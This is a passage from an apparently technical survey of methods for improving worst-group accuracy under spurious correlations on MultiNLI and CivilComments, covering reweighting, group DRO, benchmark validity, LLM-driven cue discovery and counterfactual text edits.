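This version (BR-DRO) reached 68.9% worst-group accuracy on CivilComments and 91.0% average accuracy. Worst-group accuracy was 57.2% for standard training and 60.2% for CVaR DRO, which doesn't restrict the choice of examples in this way. In the same comparison, plain class reweighting reached 67.7% in the worst group and 91.7% on average. BR-DRO's worst-group accuracy was 1.2 points higher than that of class reweighting, with a standard error of 0.7 for each.

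### Methods from 2026

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces POTER, which compares the training data with a reference set instead of using the first model's errors. The reference set is made from validation examples and gives most of the weight to the rare groups, so POTER needs group labels for the validation set but not for the training set.

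Optimal transport is the problem of finding the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. Here the cost of moving weight from a training example to a reference example is the squared distance between their features, and weight can move only between examples with the same label. The solution gives every training example a number *f*<sub>i</sub>, which measures how much the total cost would rise if that example had slightly more weight. Examples that resemble the reference set have a low *f*<sub>i</sub>. POTER turns these numbers into training weights:

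$$w_i = \frac{e^{-f_i / \tau}}{\sum_j e^{-f_j / \tau}}$$

With τ = 1, an example whose *f* is 2 lower than another's gets about 7.4 times the weight. The classifier then trains once on the weighted data.

Jo and colleagues list CivilComments results for POTER and a range of other methods, including GIC and LEIA. GIC infers each example's group, then trains on the inferred groups. LEIA, also from 2026, uses low-rank adaptation, which adjusts a trained model through a small number of extra parameters.

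| Method | Group labels used | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | none | 58.6% | 92.1% |
| Correct-N-Contrast | validation set | 68.9% | 81.7% |
| JTT | validation set | 69.3% | 91.1% |
| POTER | validation set | 71.0% | 89.9% |
| GIC | validation set | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| LEIA | validation set | 72.9% | 90.9% |
| Group DRO | training and validation sets | 69.0% | 89.9% |

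LEIA has the highest worst-group accuracy here, and its average accuracy is 1.2 points below standard training's. Its worst-group accuracy is 3.7 points above that of Koh and colleagues' class-balanced model, although that model was the smaller DistilBERT. In the five years since JTT, further work has raised worst-group accuracy on this benchmark by less than four points.

Jo and colleagues did not test MultiNLI. POTER's clearest advantage is on image data with wrong labels.

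### Tuning on validation data with group labels

Most of these methods still use group labels to choose their settings. JTT has to decide when to stop the first model and how much weight to give its errors, and Liu and colleagues made both choices by worst-group accuracy on a validation set. When they chose by average accuracy instead, most of the benefit disappeared. They ran this test only on images:

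| Method | Waterbirds, tuned on average | Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | CelebA, tuned on average | CelebA, tuned on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| LfF | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

All figures are worst-group test accuracies. Standard training reached 72.6% and 47.2% when tuned on the worst group, and JTT did worse than this when tuned without group labels. Tuning for average accuracy tends to favour longer training and weaker regularization, and a first model trained that way makes fewer informative mistakes.

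The evidence for text comes from Paranjape and colleagues. Without group labels for tuning, JTT's accuracy on toxic comments that mention Black people was 17.6 points below that of standard training. On MultiNLI, JTT still trailed standard training, at 74.3% against 78.0%, even when they chose the model by its accuracy on contradictions with negation, so tuning can't fully explain the gap there. JTT's error set contains few contradictions with negation, so the method gives that group less weight by design.

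A few group labels may be enough for tuning. Liu and colleagues got the full benefit of JTT with group labels for 119 Waterbirds images or 993 CelebA images. In *Bitrate-Constrained DRO*, group labels for 5% of the tuning examples raised JTT's worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 42.1% to 80.5%. With no group labels, the paper's own method, BR-DRO, did somewhat better than JTT, at 52% to 56%, but this was still about 25 points below its result with them.

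AGRO goes further and chooses its settings by accuracy on the groups it discovers. Paranjape and colleagues got the same MultiNLI result when they used the known group instead.

If validation group labels exist, though, a researcher can also train on them. DFR uses them to refit the last layer, and its worst-group accuracy was 74.7% on MultiNLI and 70.1% on CivilComments, compared with 72.6% and 69.3% for JTT. DFR's average accuracy was 3.5 points higher than JTT's on MultiNLI but 3.9 points lower on CivilComments.

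Someone must know the cue to label even a small set of examples by group, and tuning on that set does little about cues not covered by the labels, such as "not" in MultiNLI.

### Mislabelled examples in the error set

When an example is mislabelled, the first model is counted as wrong if it classifies the example correctly. Its error set therefore includes mislabelled examples as well as exceptions to the cue, and the second model's training gives extra weight to both.

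In MultiNLI, mislabeled pairs could easily outnumber the exceptions to the negation cue. Other workers checked the pairs in the official development and test sets, and the majority label differed from the writer's for about 5.6% of them. Most training pairs had no such check. At the same rate, about 11,500 of the 206,175 training pairs would have a label that most people would reject. If JTT's first model predicted the majority's label for just half of these, the error set would contain more than four times as many mislabeled pairs as neutral pairs with negation.

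In CivilComments, the effect of a rating error depends on its direction. The first model predicts "harmless" for nearly every comment. If raters miss a veiled insult and label it harmless, the prediction matches the label, and the comment stays out of the error set. But if they wrongly label a harmless comment about gay people as toxic, the prediction doesn't match, and the comment gets six times the weight. JTT then strengthens the association between "gay" and "toxic" that it should weaken, and class balancing has the same problem.

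Experiments with deliberately wrong labels confirm that the problem can be severe, though these experiments used only images. Jo and colleagues flipped some of the training labels in Waterbirds and measured worst-group accuracy. The methods they tested included AFR, which gives extra weight to high-loss examples when it refits the last layer, and KNN-RAD, which first corrects labels using similar examples.

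| Method | No labels flipped | 10% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 52.2% |
| AFR | 88.3% | 58.7% | 52.9% |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0% | 82.4% | 68.9% |
| POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 85.3% |

Group DRO also fails when training labels are noisy, even though it has group labels, because it gives more weight to groups with high loss. POTER still works because it weights examples by their resemblance to a reference set and doesn't use the loss. A landbird mislabelled "waterbird" doesn't resemble the waterbirds in that set, so it gets little weight. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* reports a similar advantage over JTT on noisy versions of Waterbirds and CelebA. Its method gives extra weight only to groups that a simple rule can pick out, and no simple rule can single out randomly mislabelled images.

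Neither defence necessarily works for toxicity labels. Random flips have no pattern, but if raters misjudge harmless comments about one group more often than those about others, even a simple rule can identify the misjudged comments. POTER also relies on correct validation labels, and in CivilComments these come from the same kind of majority vote as the training labels.

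## Comparisons of many methods under one protocol

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, JTT raised worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI from 67.9% with standard training to 72.6%. A later team reran both methods with the same model, amount of tuning and rule for choosing the final model. JTT reached 67.5% and standard training reached 67.6%.

Results from separate papers don't form a ranking, partly because the papers use different pretrained models. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two of these models on CivilComments with standard training, and worst-group accuracy was 65.6% for BERT and 51.8% for DistilBERT. This gap is larger than the gain Liu and colleagues report for JTT on that dataset.

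Papers also differ in training time, in the number of settings tried and in whether group labels are used to choose among them. Group definitions vary too, so a worst-group figure for CivilComments can refer to 4 groups or 16, and one for MultiNLI can be based on a list of 4 negation words or 17.

### Two large comparisons

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared seven methods on MultiNLI, CivilComments and the image datasets Waterbirds and CelebA. For each method and dataset, they trained five models with each of 50 random combinations of settings, about 7,000 models in all. The text models were BERT, trained for up to seven passes over the data. The researchers chose the settings and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data, so every method got some help from group labels.

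Yang and colleagues compared 20 methods on 12 datasets, including chest X-rays and clinical notes, and trained over 10,000 models. For each method, they tried 16 random hyperparameter combinations and then trained three models with the best combination. They ran the comparison with group labels for both training and validation data, for validation data only, and for neither. Without group labels for training, a method such as group DRO treats each class as a group.

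The table shows worst-group test accuracy for methods that at least one of the teams tested. Figures can be compared only within a column.

| Method | Group labels used beyond tuning | MultiNLI, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues | MultiNLI, Yang and colleagues | CivilComments, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues | CivilComments, Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | no | 67.6% | 69.5% | 61.3% | 63.2% |
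| JTT | no | 67.5% | 68.4% | 67.8% | 64.3% |
| Class balancing, resampling | no | 68.0% | 67.5% | 67.5% | 68.2% |
| Class balancing, discarding | no | 64.9% | | 51.2% | |
| Group balancing, resampling | yes | 69.6% | 72.3%* | 72.0% | 73.3%* |
| Group balancing, discarding | yes | 68.9% | | 71.8% | |
| DFR | yes | | 68.5%* | | 69.6%* |
| Group DRO | yes | 78.0% | 76.0%* | 69.9% | 70.6%* |

For the figures with an asterisk, Yang and colleagues chose each method's settings by its accuracy on the test set, to find the best it could do. That gives these methods an advantage over the others in the same column.

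The two CivilComments columns also come from different data. Yang and colleagues list 71,854 test examples, while the standard test set has 133,782 comments. Their total equals the sum of the 16 group sizes, so they seem to have dropped every comment that mentions no identity and entered each remaining comment once for every identity it mentions.

Despite these differences, the two teams' results mostly agree. On MultiNLI, group DRO clearly outperforms standard training, while JTT and class balancing don't help. On CivilComments, group balancing does slightly better than group DRO. The results differ most for JTT on CivilComments, where it gained 6.5 points in one comparison and 1.1 in the other.

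### How large a gap has to be

The MultiNLI results include an unintended test of how much these figures vary by chance. MultiNLI's three labels are almost equally common, so balancing the classes by discarding examples removes only 309 of 206,175 training pairs. Training on the balanced data is therefore nearly the same as standard training, but its worst-group accuracy was 2.7 points lower.

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suggest that discarding did badly because it can drop the rare examples that matter most, but it drops almost nothing on MultiNLI, so that can't be the reason there. Chance differences between training runs don't explain the gap well, because with standard deviations of 1.2 and 1.4 points over five runs, the difference between the averages has a standard error of only about 0.8 points. More likely, the random search happened to find better settings for one method than for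 the other, and the published error margins don't include this variation.

Yang and colleagues' results vary by a similar amount. Without group labels, their six methods that reweight, resample or otherwise correct for class size scored between 63.6% and 66.8% on MultiNLI, even though its classes are almost the same size. A lead of two or three points on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

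In Youbi Idrissi and colleagues' comparison, group DRO beat group balancing by 8.4 points, which is well outside this range. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, group DRO led the next-best method, LISA, by only 2.7 points, with LISA reaching 73.3%. LISA uses group labels to choose pairs of examples and trains on blends of them. On CivilComments, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between group DRO and the two kinds of group balancing.

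### What group labels add in training

On CivilComments, resampling by group scored 4.5 points higher than resampling by class in one comparison and 5.1 points higher in the other. Koh and colleagues had found no such benefit, but they defined groups using only mentions of Black people, whereas Youbi Idrissi and colleagues trained with groups based on whether a comment mentions any of the eight identities.

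Their group counts explain why class balancing leaves room for improvement. In the training data, 16.4% of comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 7.9% of the others. Class balancing multiplies the odds of "toxic" by the ratio of harmless to toxic comments, which is 7.8:

$$\frac{17{,}784}{90{,}337} \times 7.8 \approx 1.54, \qquad \frac{12{,}731}{148{,}186} \times 7.8 \approx 0.67$$

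After class balancing, toxic comments carry 61% of the weight among comments that mention an identity and 40% among the rest. A mention alone now makes "toxic" the better guess, which it did not in the original data. Group balancing brings both shares to 50%.

On MultiNLI, group DRO helps much more than group balancing, although both use the same groups. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that balancing is too drastic for such a mild cue. Only 7% of pairs contain a listed negation word, so a model has to learn mostly from other features. Discarding pairs until the groups are equal keeps only about 2% of the entailment pairs that have no negation word. On their account, the model loses more from the missing data than it gains from the weaker cue.

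They argue that resampling has a similar effect when training stops early, because the model never sees some of the common examples. After *k* random draws from a group of *N* examples, the expected number of different examples is

$$N \left( 1 - \left( 1 - \frac{1}{N} \right)^k \right)$$

The best resampled model for MultiNLI stopped after two passes, or about 68,700 draws per group. By this formula, it saw around 64% of the 67,376 entailments without negation. Resampling missed about 36% of this group, while discarding removed 98% of it, yet the two versions of group balancing scored within a point of each other. Lack of data may explain the result for discarding, but it explains the result for resampling less convincingly.

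Youbi Idrissi and colleagues illustrate their view with one pair, which they say they picked by hand. In the premise, a narrator examines coffee cups, "remembering" who had brought Cynthia her coffee. In the hypothesis, the narrator "forgot" who had prepared it. The group DRO model correctly answered "contradiction" and was sensitive to the word "remembering", while both group-balanced models got the pair wrong.

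Yang and colleagues also measured how strong the cues are. They divided the mutual information between cue and label by the average uncertainty of the two:

$$\frac{2 \, I(A; Y)}{H(A) + H(Y)}$$

The paper's measure of spurious correlation is 1 if the cue and the label determine each other and 0 if they are unrelated. It is 0.67 for Waterbirds, 0.04 for MultiNLI and 0.02 for CivilComments, so the paper doesn't count either text dataset as a case of spurious correlation. It classes MultiNLI as "attribute imbalance", meaning that some cue values are rare, and CivilComments as a mixture of attribute imbalance and class imbalance.

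MultiNLI's value is low largely because negation words are rare, but a model can still learn to rely on them. Even so, the low values help explain why methods that work well on Waterbirds often achieve little on text. Across 12 datasets, Yang and colleagues found that existing methods improved worst-group accuracy where the main problem was spurious correlation or class imbalance, but barely improved it where the main problem was attribute imbalance.

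### Choosing settings without group labels

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also chose their models by average validation accuracy, as someone without group labels might. Averaged over the four datasets, worst-group accuracy fell by 10.4 points for balancing groups by discarding examples, 14.9 for group DRO, 15.6 for standard training and 19.7 for JTT. These losses are larger than most differences between methods. The researchers concluded that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

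Yang and colleagues found a substitute that needs only the ordinary class labels: worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on the label the model predicts least accurately. They first tested it as a rule for when to stop training, and compared each rule with an ideal one that stops when worst-group accuracy on the test set is highest.

| Stopping rule | Loss on MultiNLI | Loss on CivilComments | Average loss, 12 datasets |
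|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 1.9 points | 3.2 points | 2.4 points |
| Highest average accuracy | 3.7 points | 13.7 points | 10.2 points |

The rule helps most on CivilComments, because toxic comments are rare there. On MultiNLI, where the labels are equally common, average accuracy was already a reasonable guide.

Choosing the other settings this way as well is riskier. Yang and colleagues report that doing without group labels for validation cost less than two points on average, but their detailed tables show larger losses on the two text datasets. Over the 17 methods that they tested in both conditions, the average loss was about 4.8 points on CivilComments and 3.5 on MultiNLI. It also varied greatly between methods:

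| Method, without group labels in training | CivilComments, chosen by worst group | CivilComments, chosen by worst class | MultiNLI, chosen by worst group | MultiNLI, chosen by worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 63.2% | 63.2% | 69.5% | 66.4% |
| JTT | 64.3% | 51.0% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CVaR DRO | 68.7% | 62.9% | 63.0% | 48.2% |
| Class reweighting | 69.9% | 59.3% | 67.8% | 64.2% |
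| Last layer refitted on class-balanced data | 68.5% | 67.8% | 65.4% | 65.4% |

On CivilComments, class reweighting fell from nearly seven points above standard training to four points below it. Worst-class accuracy favours models that do equally well on toxic and harmless comments overall. Such models have to flag more comments, and the extra false alarms probably fall mostly on groups where accuracy was already low, such as harmless comments about Black people. Refitting only the last layer may have lost so little because it has fewer settings to get wrong.

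With no group labels at all, no method beat standard training on MultiNLI by more than 0.4 points.

Worst-group accuracy can also be a poor guide to which model a site should use. Yang and colleagues found that it tends to rise as worst-class precision falls. A label's precision is how often the model is right when it predicts that label, and on CivilComments it is lowest for "toxic". When they balanced the groups by resampling, worst-group accuracy rose from 63.7% to 73.3%, but precision for "toxic" fell from 57.8% to 50.2%, so about half of the comments the model flagged were not toxic.

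### Agreement between benchmarks

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues ended by asking whether these benchmarks represent a real problem. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) asked whether the same methods do well across the benchmarks. They took the worst-group accuracies that Yang and colleagues had published and calculated how strongly the methods' accuracies were correlated between each pair of datasets. Even Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated, and Waterbirds and NICO++, another image dataset, were negatively correlated. DFR was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

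Across 19 methods, the published accuracies on CivilComments and MultiNLI have a correlation of about 0.32. With so few methods, this result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from −0.16 to 0.67. Excluding LDAM, a method for rare classes that scored 37.4% on CivilComments and 69.6% on MultiNLI, raises the correlation to about 0.52.

Bell and colleagues then proposed three requirements for a benchmark. Standard training should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and the benchmark should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do. To decide which benchmarks are similar, they measured how much the cue adds to the difficulty of the task:

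$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{labels of the worst group} \mid \text{group-reweighted model})}{P(\text{labels of the worst group} \mid \text{standard model})}$$

*K* is high if reweighting the groups makes the correct labels in the worst test group much more probable. It was 1.32 for Waterbirds, 1.00 for CivilComments and −0.15 for MultiNLI, where reweighting made the correct labels slightly less probable.

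A benchmark that is valid by this standard should agree less with other benchmarks as the difference in *K* grows. Bell and colleagues scored how steeply agreement falls, where higher is better. Waterbirds scored 0.41, CivilComments 0.30 and MultiNLI −0.04. MultiNLI met the first two requirements but failed this one, and they concluded that it is not a meaningful test of methods against spurious correlations. They added that they were not criticizing the dataset itself, which Williams and colleagues built for a different purpose.

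Two problems weaken the verdict on MultiNLI. Bell and colleagues note that *K* depends on the model and that values for BERT can't be compared with values for image networks, but MultiNLI's score depends on such comparisons because nearly all the benchmarks in their study are image datasets. Worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI also varied far more between methods in their new runs than in Yang and colleagues' published table, with a standard deviation of 10.9 points compared with about 3.3. A few failed runs could have produced much of that spread and distorted the correlations.

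Bell and colleagues recommend that someone with a new dataset calculate its *K*, find the valid benchmark with the closest *K*, and use the method that did best on that benchmark. They compared this approach with choosing the method with the best average over all benchmarks, or over only the valid ones. Their approach gave the best result, or tied for it, on five of eight datasets, mostly by small margins.

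All eight were image datasets. The recipe offers little guidance for text, since MultiNLI was rejected and CivilComments was the only text benchmark left. The choice hardly mattered on CivilComments, where group DRO reached 72.53% and group balancing by resampling reached 72.50%.

### Results under different group definitions

A model's worst-group accuracy can change when the groups are defined differently, even if its predictions stay the same. The four-group version of CivilComments combines all identities, so it would hide how much more often Koh and colleagues' models flagged harmless comments about Black people than harmless comments about Christians.

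The 16 standard groups can hide failures in the same way. Suppose 1,000 harmless comments mention Muslims, and 100 of these also mention women. If a model classifies only 20% of those 100 correctly but 90% of the other 900, its accuracy on the whole group is still 83%. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* cites this kind of concern about methods, such as group DRO, that protect a few groups fixed in advance.

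The same paper includes a test with 72 groups, made by combining eight identities, singly or in pairs, into 36 sets and splitting each set by the two labels. Every method, including group DRO trained with known identities, did worse on these groups than on the usual ones.

Chance alone lowers measured worst-group accuracy when groups are smaller and more numerous. If a model's true accuracy is 75% on every group, its measured worst-group accuracy would average about 72% with 16 separate groups of 500 test comments each, and about 65% with 72 groups of 100 comments each. A fair test of combined identities therefore needs many more labelled comments for each combination.

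## Experiments that edit the text

To find out whether a model uses a cue, researchers can change the cue in a text, keep the correct label the same, and see whether the prediction moves. If *x* is the original text, *x′* the edited one and *c* the label that the cue points to, the effect is

$$\Delta p = p(c \mid x') - p(c \mid x)$$

If a premise says that a museum closed its east wing in March, "The museum never closed any of its rooms" and "The museum kept every room open" both contradict it. If BERT gives "contradiction" a probability of 95% for the sentence with "never" and 80% for the one without it, Δ*p* is −15 points. The edit caused the drop, and if it changed little besides the negation, the drop is probably due to removing the negation.

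Editing the text is a more direct test of whether the model uses the cue than word counts or accuracy by group. It can also be done on real text instead of template sentences.

### A search for cues that ends in edits

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava automate both the search for cues and the test. Their procedure has six steps:

1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples in small batches, without labels, and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. One such pattern checks whether the hypothesis contains any of 21 negation words, including "not" and contractions.
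2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches the description, and GPT-4o rewrites code that doesn't. The software then drops near-duplicates.
3. A statistical filter keeps a pattern if it raises the odds of some label at least 1.5-fold, and if the link is significant in two separate parts of the data. The ten patterns with the best scores for strength, coverage and precision go forward.
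4. A screening test looks at examples where the pattern points to the wrong label. The classifier must predict that label more often there than on examples without the pattern.
5. GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern. The code confirms the removal, and Qwen3-32B judges the label of the edited text without seeing what it is supposed to be.
6. A pattern counts as used if removing it lowers the probability of its label by more than three points on average, with a p-value below 0.01.

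For MultiNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, of which 172 remained before the statistical filter. For CivilComments, the numbers were 1,695 and 223.

### Which MultiNLI cues the models use

The edits confirmed nine of the ten MultiNLI patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Each model's confirmed patterns were the same in all three training runs. The shifts reported below are for BERT.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Average shift | Confirmed for |
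|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | 106 | −15.0 points | both |
| More than half of the words shared | Entailment | 3.2 | 188 | −13.2 points | both |
| Shared words over 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.1 | 141 | −11.4 points | both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.3 | 93 | −11.1 points | both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | 421 | −7.9 points | both |
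| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.6 | 152 | −8.6 points | both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | 78 | −6.8 points | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.4 | 75 | −6.7 points | BERT |
| Words like "all" or "no" in both, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.1 | 47 | −10.1 points | BERT |
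| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | 27 | −7.4 points | neither |

RoBERTa did not detectably use three contradiction cues that BERT used, but all three are combinations of words. The plain negation cue affected RoBERTa's predictions as well as BERT's.

Ravuru and Srivastava conclude from the last row that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. The row is weak evidence for this, because BERT's shift of 7.4 points is about as large as its shift for negation words in general, and the test had only 27 pairs. They estimate that the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

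The 7.9-point shift for negation was measured on contradiction pairs, where negation is a cue for the correct answer. It therefore shows that negation adds to BERT's confidence when the cue is helpful. The evidence that negation also misleads BERT comes separately, from the errors on neutral and entailed pairs. The edited pairs also came from the training data. A network tends to be most confident about sentences it has already seen, so any rewording might lower its confidence somewhat. Control edits that reword a pair but keep the negation would measure this effect, and the paper reports none.

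Two results suggest that rewording alone doesn't explain the shifts. For RoBERTa, removing "no" or "none" after a premise with "is" or "was" had almost no effect (p = 0.91). Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the procedure on two sets of film reviews, where it found patterns such as "superb" and "terrible". None of the 13 patterns that could be tested passed, and the average shifts were below one point. The film reviews are an imperfect control, because a review that stays negative without "terrible" still has other words that express the writer's opinion.

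### Which CivilComments cues the models use

The search on CivilComments had no access to the identity annotations, but the ten patterns it found covered six of the eight identities, missing only male and female. Three patterns were unrelated to identity: insults such as "idiot", frequent use of "you", and interjections.

Both models passed the test for all ten. Removing terms for sexual orientation and removing racial or ethnic terms each lowered BERT's toxicity probability by 49 points on average, and removing religious terms lowered it by 43. Removing insults lowered it the most, by 67 points.

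These figures overstate the effect of each cue. When a comment matched several patterns, GPT-4o removed all of them, so a comment that lost the word "gay" may also have lost the word "idiot". Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat the shifts as upper bounds. In a stricter test that removed one pattern and kept the others, nine of the ten patterns still passed with BERT, and only interjections failed.

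The result for insults also shows that a cue can cause a large shift without being spurious, since calling someone an idiot is often what makes a comment toxic. The edits can show that a model uses a feature, but people have to decide whether the model should use it.

### Debiasing with the patterns

Each pattern is a piece of code, so it can also sort the training data into groups. Ravuru and Srivastava used these groups in place of human group labels for several debiasing methods. LEACE erases the directions in a network's features that encode the cues. SCER penalizes reliance on such directions during training. For MultiNLI, SCER used the standard negation groups instead of the discovered patterns. JTT used no groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the six MultiNLI groups defined by label and negation, and on the 16 CivilComments groups.

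| Method | MultiNLI, BERT | MultiNLI, RoBERTa | CivilComments, BERT | CivilComments, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 62.1% | 71.3% | 59.0% | 55.7% |
| DFR | 37.9% | 70.9% | 71.8% | 72.1% |
| DFR, whole network retrained | 68.6% | 74.0% | 67.0% | 71.8% |
| Product of experts | 71.3% | 77.0% | 66.0% | 64.9% |
| Product of experts, groups reweighted | 73.2% | 77.0% | 64.7% | 61.8% |
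| SCER | 73.9% | 77.0% | 67.1% | 67.6% |
| LEACE | 35.2% | 71.3% | 65.4% | 64.6% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 70.1% | | |

DFR is the best method on CivilComments but one of the two worst for BERT on MultiNLI. The reweighted product of experts is near the top on MultiNLI but last among the debiasing methods on CivilComments. The MultiNLI differences are based on few examples. The hardest group has 87 pairs, so SCER's 12-point lead over standard training amounts to about ten more correct answers.

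Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that DFR fails on MultiNLI because the cues are spread over three labels, and refitting only the last layer can't correct for that. This is hard to reconcile with Kirichenko and colleagues' results, where refitting only BERT's last layer raised worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI to 74.7%. Kirichenko and colleagues used the negation groups and fitted the layer to held-out data, whereas Ravuru and Srivastava took their groups from the training data and defined them by nine patterns, several of them about word overlap. When Ravuru and Srivastava tried a penalty like Kirichenko and colleagues', BERT's average accuracy on MultiNLI ranged from 51.5% to 79.7% over three runs.

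On CivilComments, DFR with the discovered groups did about as well as Kirichenko and colleagues' DFR with human labels (70.1%), and average accuracy fell only from 92.6% to 91.0%. However, the groups also balance toxic and harmless comments, which is known to help on this dataset and may explain some of the improvement. A comparison in the paper supports this explanation. When Ravuru and Srivastava defined groups by the ten words most strongly linked to a label, all of them insults rather than identity terms, DFR still achieved nearly half of the improvement, reaching 64.8%, though the result varied by seven points between runs. The edits did not clearly improve the groups either. Leaving out the pattern that failed the stricter test raised BERT's score from 70.7% to 71.8%, a gain smaller than the variation between runs.

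With product of experts, the insult words gave a higher worst-group accuracy than the discovered patterns, 69.3% compared with 66.0%. The discovered patterns did worse because they made the model miss more toxic comments. Compared with the average of three simpler ways of finding cues, they lowered accuracy on toxic comments about all eight identities, by up to 5.9 points, and raised it on harmless comments about all eight, by up to 6.1 points. The gains were largest for comments about Black and LGBTQ people.

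Ravuru and Srivastava interpret this as a weaker link between identity and toxicity, but a model that had become less likely to flag any comment would produce a similar pattern. In either case, worst-group accuracy does not reflect the reduction in false flags, because the worst group in CivilComments usually consists of toxic comments.

### Training on edits that flip the label

Edited texts can also serve as training data. To create counterfactually augmented data, people change a text just enough to change its correct label. The original and edited versions differ only in the edited words but have opposite labels, so a model trained on both should learn that only those words matter.

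This works only if the edits cover every feature that affects the label. For example, a worker might turn "The two children are eating" from an entailment into a contradiction by replacing "eating" with "drinking". The word "two" now appears once with each label, so it looks as uninformative as a spurious cue, although changing it to "three" would also have flipped the label.

Joshi and He (2021) worked this out for a linear model in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. They scaled the genuine features so that their squared strengths add up to 1. On data where the spurious cue no longer predicts the label, a model trained with the edits does worse than one trained without them if the edited features account for less than about 0.77 of this total.

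They found the same problem in crowdsourced edits of SNLI. RoBERTa models trained on 1,400 examples edited only by inserting words reached 79.3% accuracy on new insertions, compared with 74.9% for models trained on ordinary SNLI examples. On edits that change a negation, the models trained on insertions reached only 55.0%, compared with 69.3% for those trained on ordinary examples.

The edits also strengthened the negation cue. Contradictions were already the most common label among SNLI pairs with "no", "not" or "n't" in the hypothesis, and their share was even larger in the edited data. Joshi and He then trained models on the edited data and on the same number of ordinary SNLI examples, and tested both on pairs where following the cue gives the wrong answer:

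| Training data | MultiNLI pairs with "and false is not true" added | MultiNLI non-contradictions with negation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI examples | 57.5% | 63.3% |
| Counterfactually augmented data | 49.6% | 55.7% |

Both differences are nearly eight points, and the standard deviations range from 1.5 to 4.6 points. The cause is probably the habit of negating sentences to make them false, which also created the correlation in MultiNLI.

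Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, avoids this by leaving the hypothesis unchanged. A language model edits the premise until the label changes, and a pair enters the data only if two language models accept it. In SNLI, "nobody is" occurs only in contradictions. After the edits, its occurrences are split evenly between contradictions and entailments.

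He tested the method on SNLI with ELECTRA-Small. His main measure was consistency, the share of pairs in which the model labels both the original and the edited example correctly.

| Training | SNLI accuracy | Accuracy on edited and original pairs | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 89.4% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| Further training on the twins only | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| Further training on the twins and fresh SNLI samples | 88.4% | 90.3% | 81.0% |

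Mixing in a new sample of ordinary SNLI pairs on each pass preserved most of the original accuracy. But the 468 test twins came from the same procedure as the training twins, so the model may have partly learned that procedure's style. The results also combine negation with other cues, such as "sleeping" and "a cat".

The method could cause two problems on MultiNLI. First, the judges assume that the premise describes everything in the scene, which is reasonable for a photo caption but not for a telephone conversation. Second, no edit produces a neutral pair, because contradictions become entailments, entailments become contradictions, and neutral pairs are split between the two. If the MultiNLI pairs with a listed negation word were edited this way, the original and edited pairs together would be 46.6% contradictions, 46.6% entailments and 6.8% neutral. Negation would no longer separate contradiction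 from entailment, but it would be evidence against "neutral", the label on which BERT already does worst when negation is present.

Label-flipping edits can backfire for identity terms too. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2022) trained BERT to detect hate speech and sexism, using data with and without such edits, and tested it on tweets that mention identities or gender.

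| Task | Training data | Harmless tweets flagged | Harmful tweets missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Original | 36% | 44% |
| Hate speech | With edits | 43% | 24% |
| Sexism | Original | 16% | 64% |
| Sexism | With edits | 37% | 33% |

Models trained on the edited data caught more abuse but also flagged more harmless text. If an editor makes a sexist tweet harmless by removing the word "women", a model trained on both versions learns that "women" is what made the tweet sexist. Models trained only on edits to identity or gender words tended to have the highest false positive rates. On the HateCheck test cases, however, training on the edits reduced BERT's false positives for hate speech from 24% to 8%. Sen and colleagues noticed that the improved cases included praise such as "I absolutely adore Muslims", and that more than half of the hate speech edits had changed emotional words,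 not identities.

### Swapping identity terms in training

Instead of flipping the label, a researcher can swap the identity and tell the model that the label stays the same. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, compared three ways to do this:

- **Blindness** replaces every identity term with the same placeholder.
- **Counterfactual augmentation** adds copies of the training comments with swapped terms and the original labels.
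- **Counterfactual logit pairing** penalizes the model for scoring a comment and its swapped copy differently.

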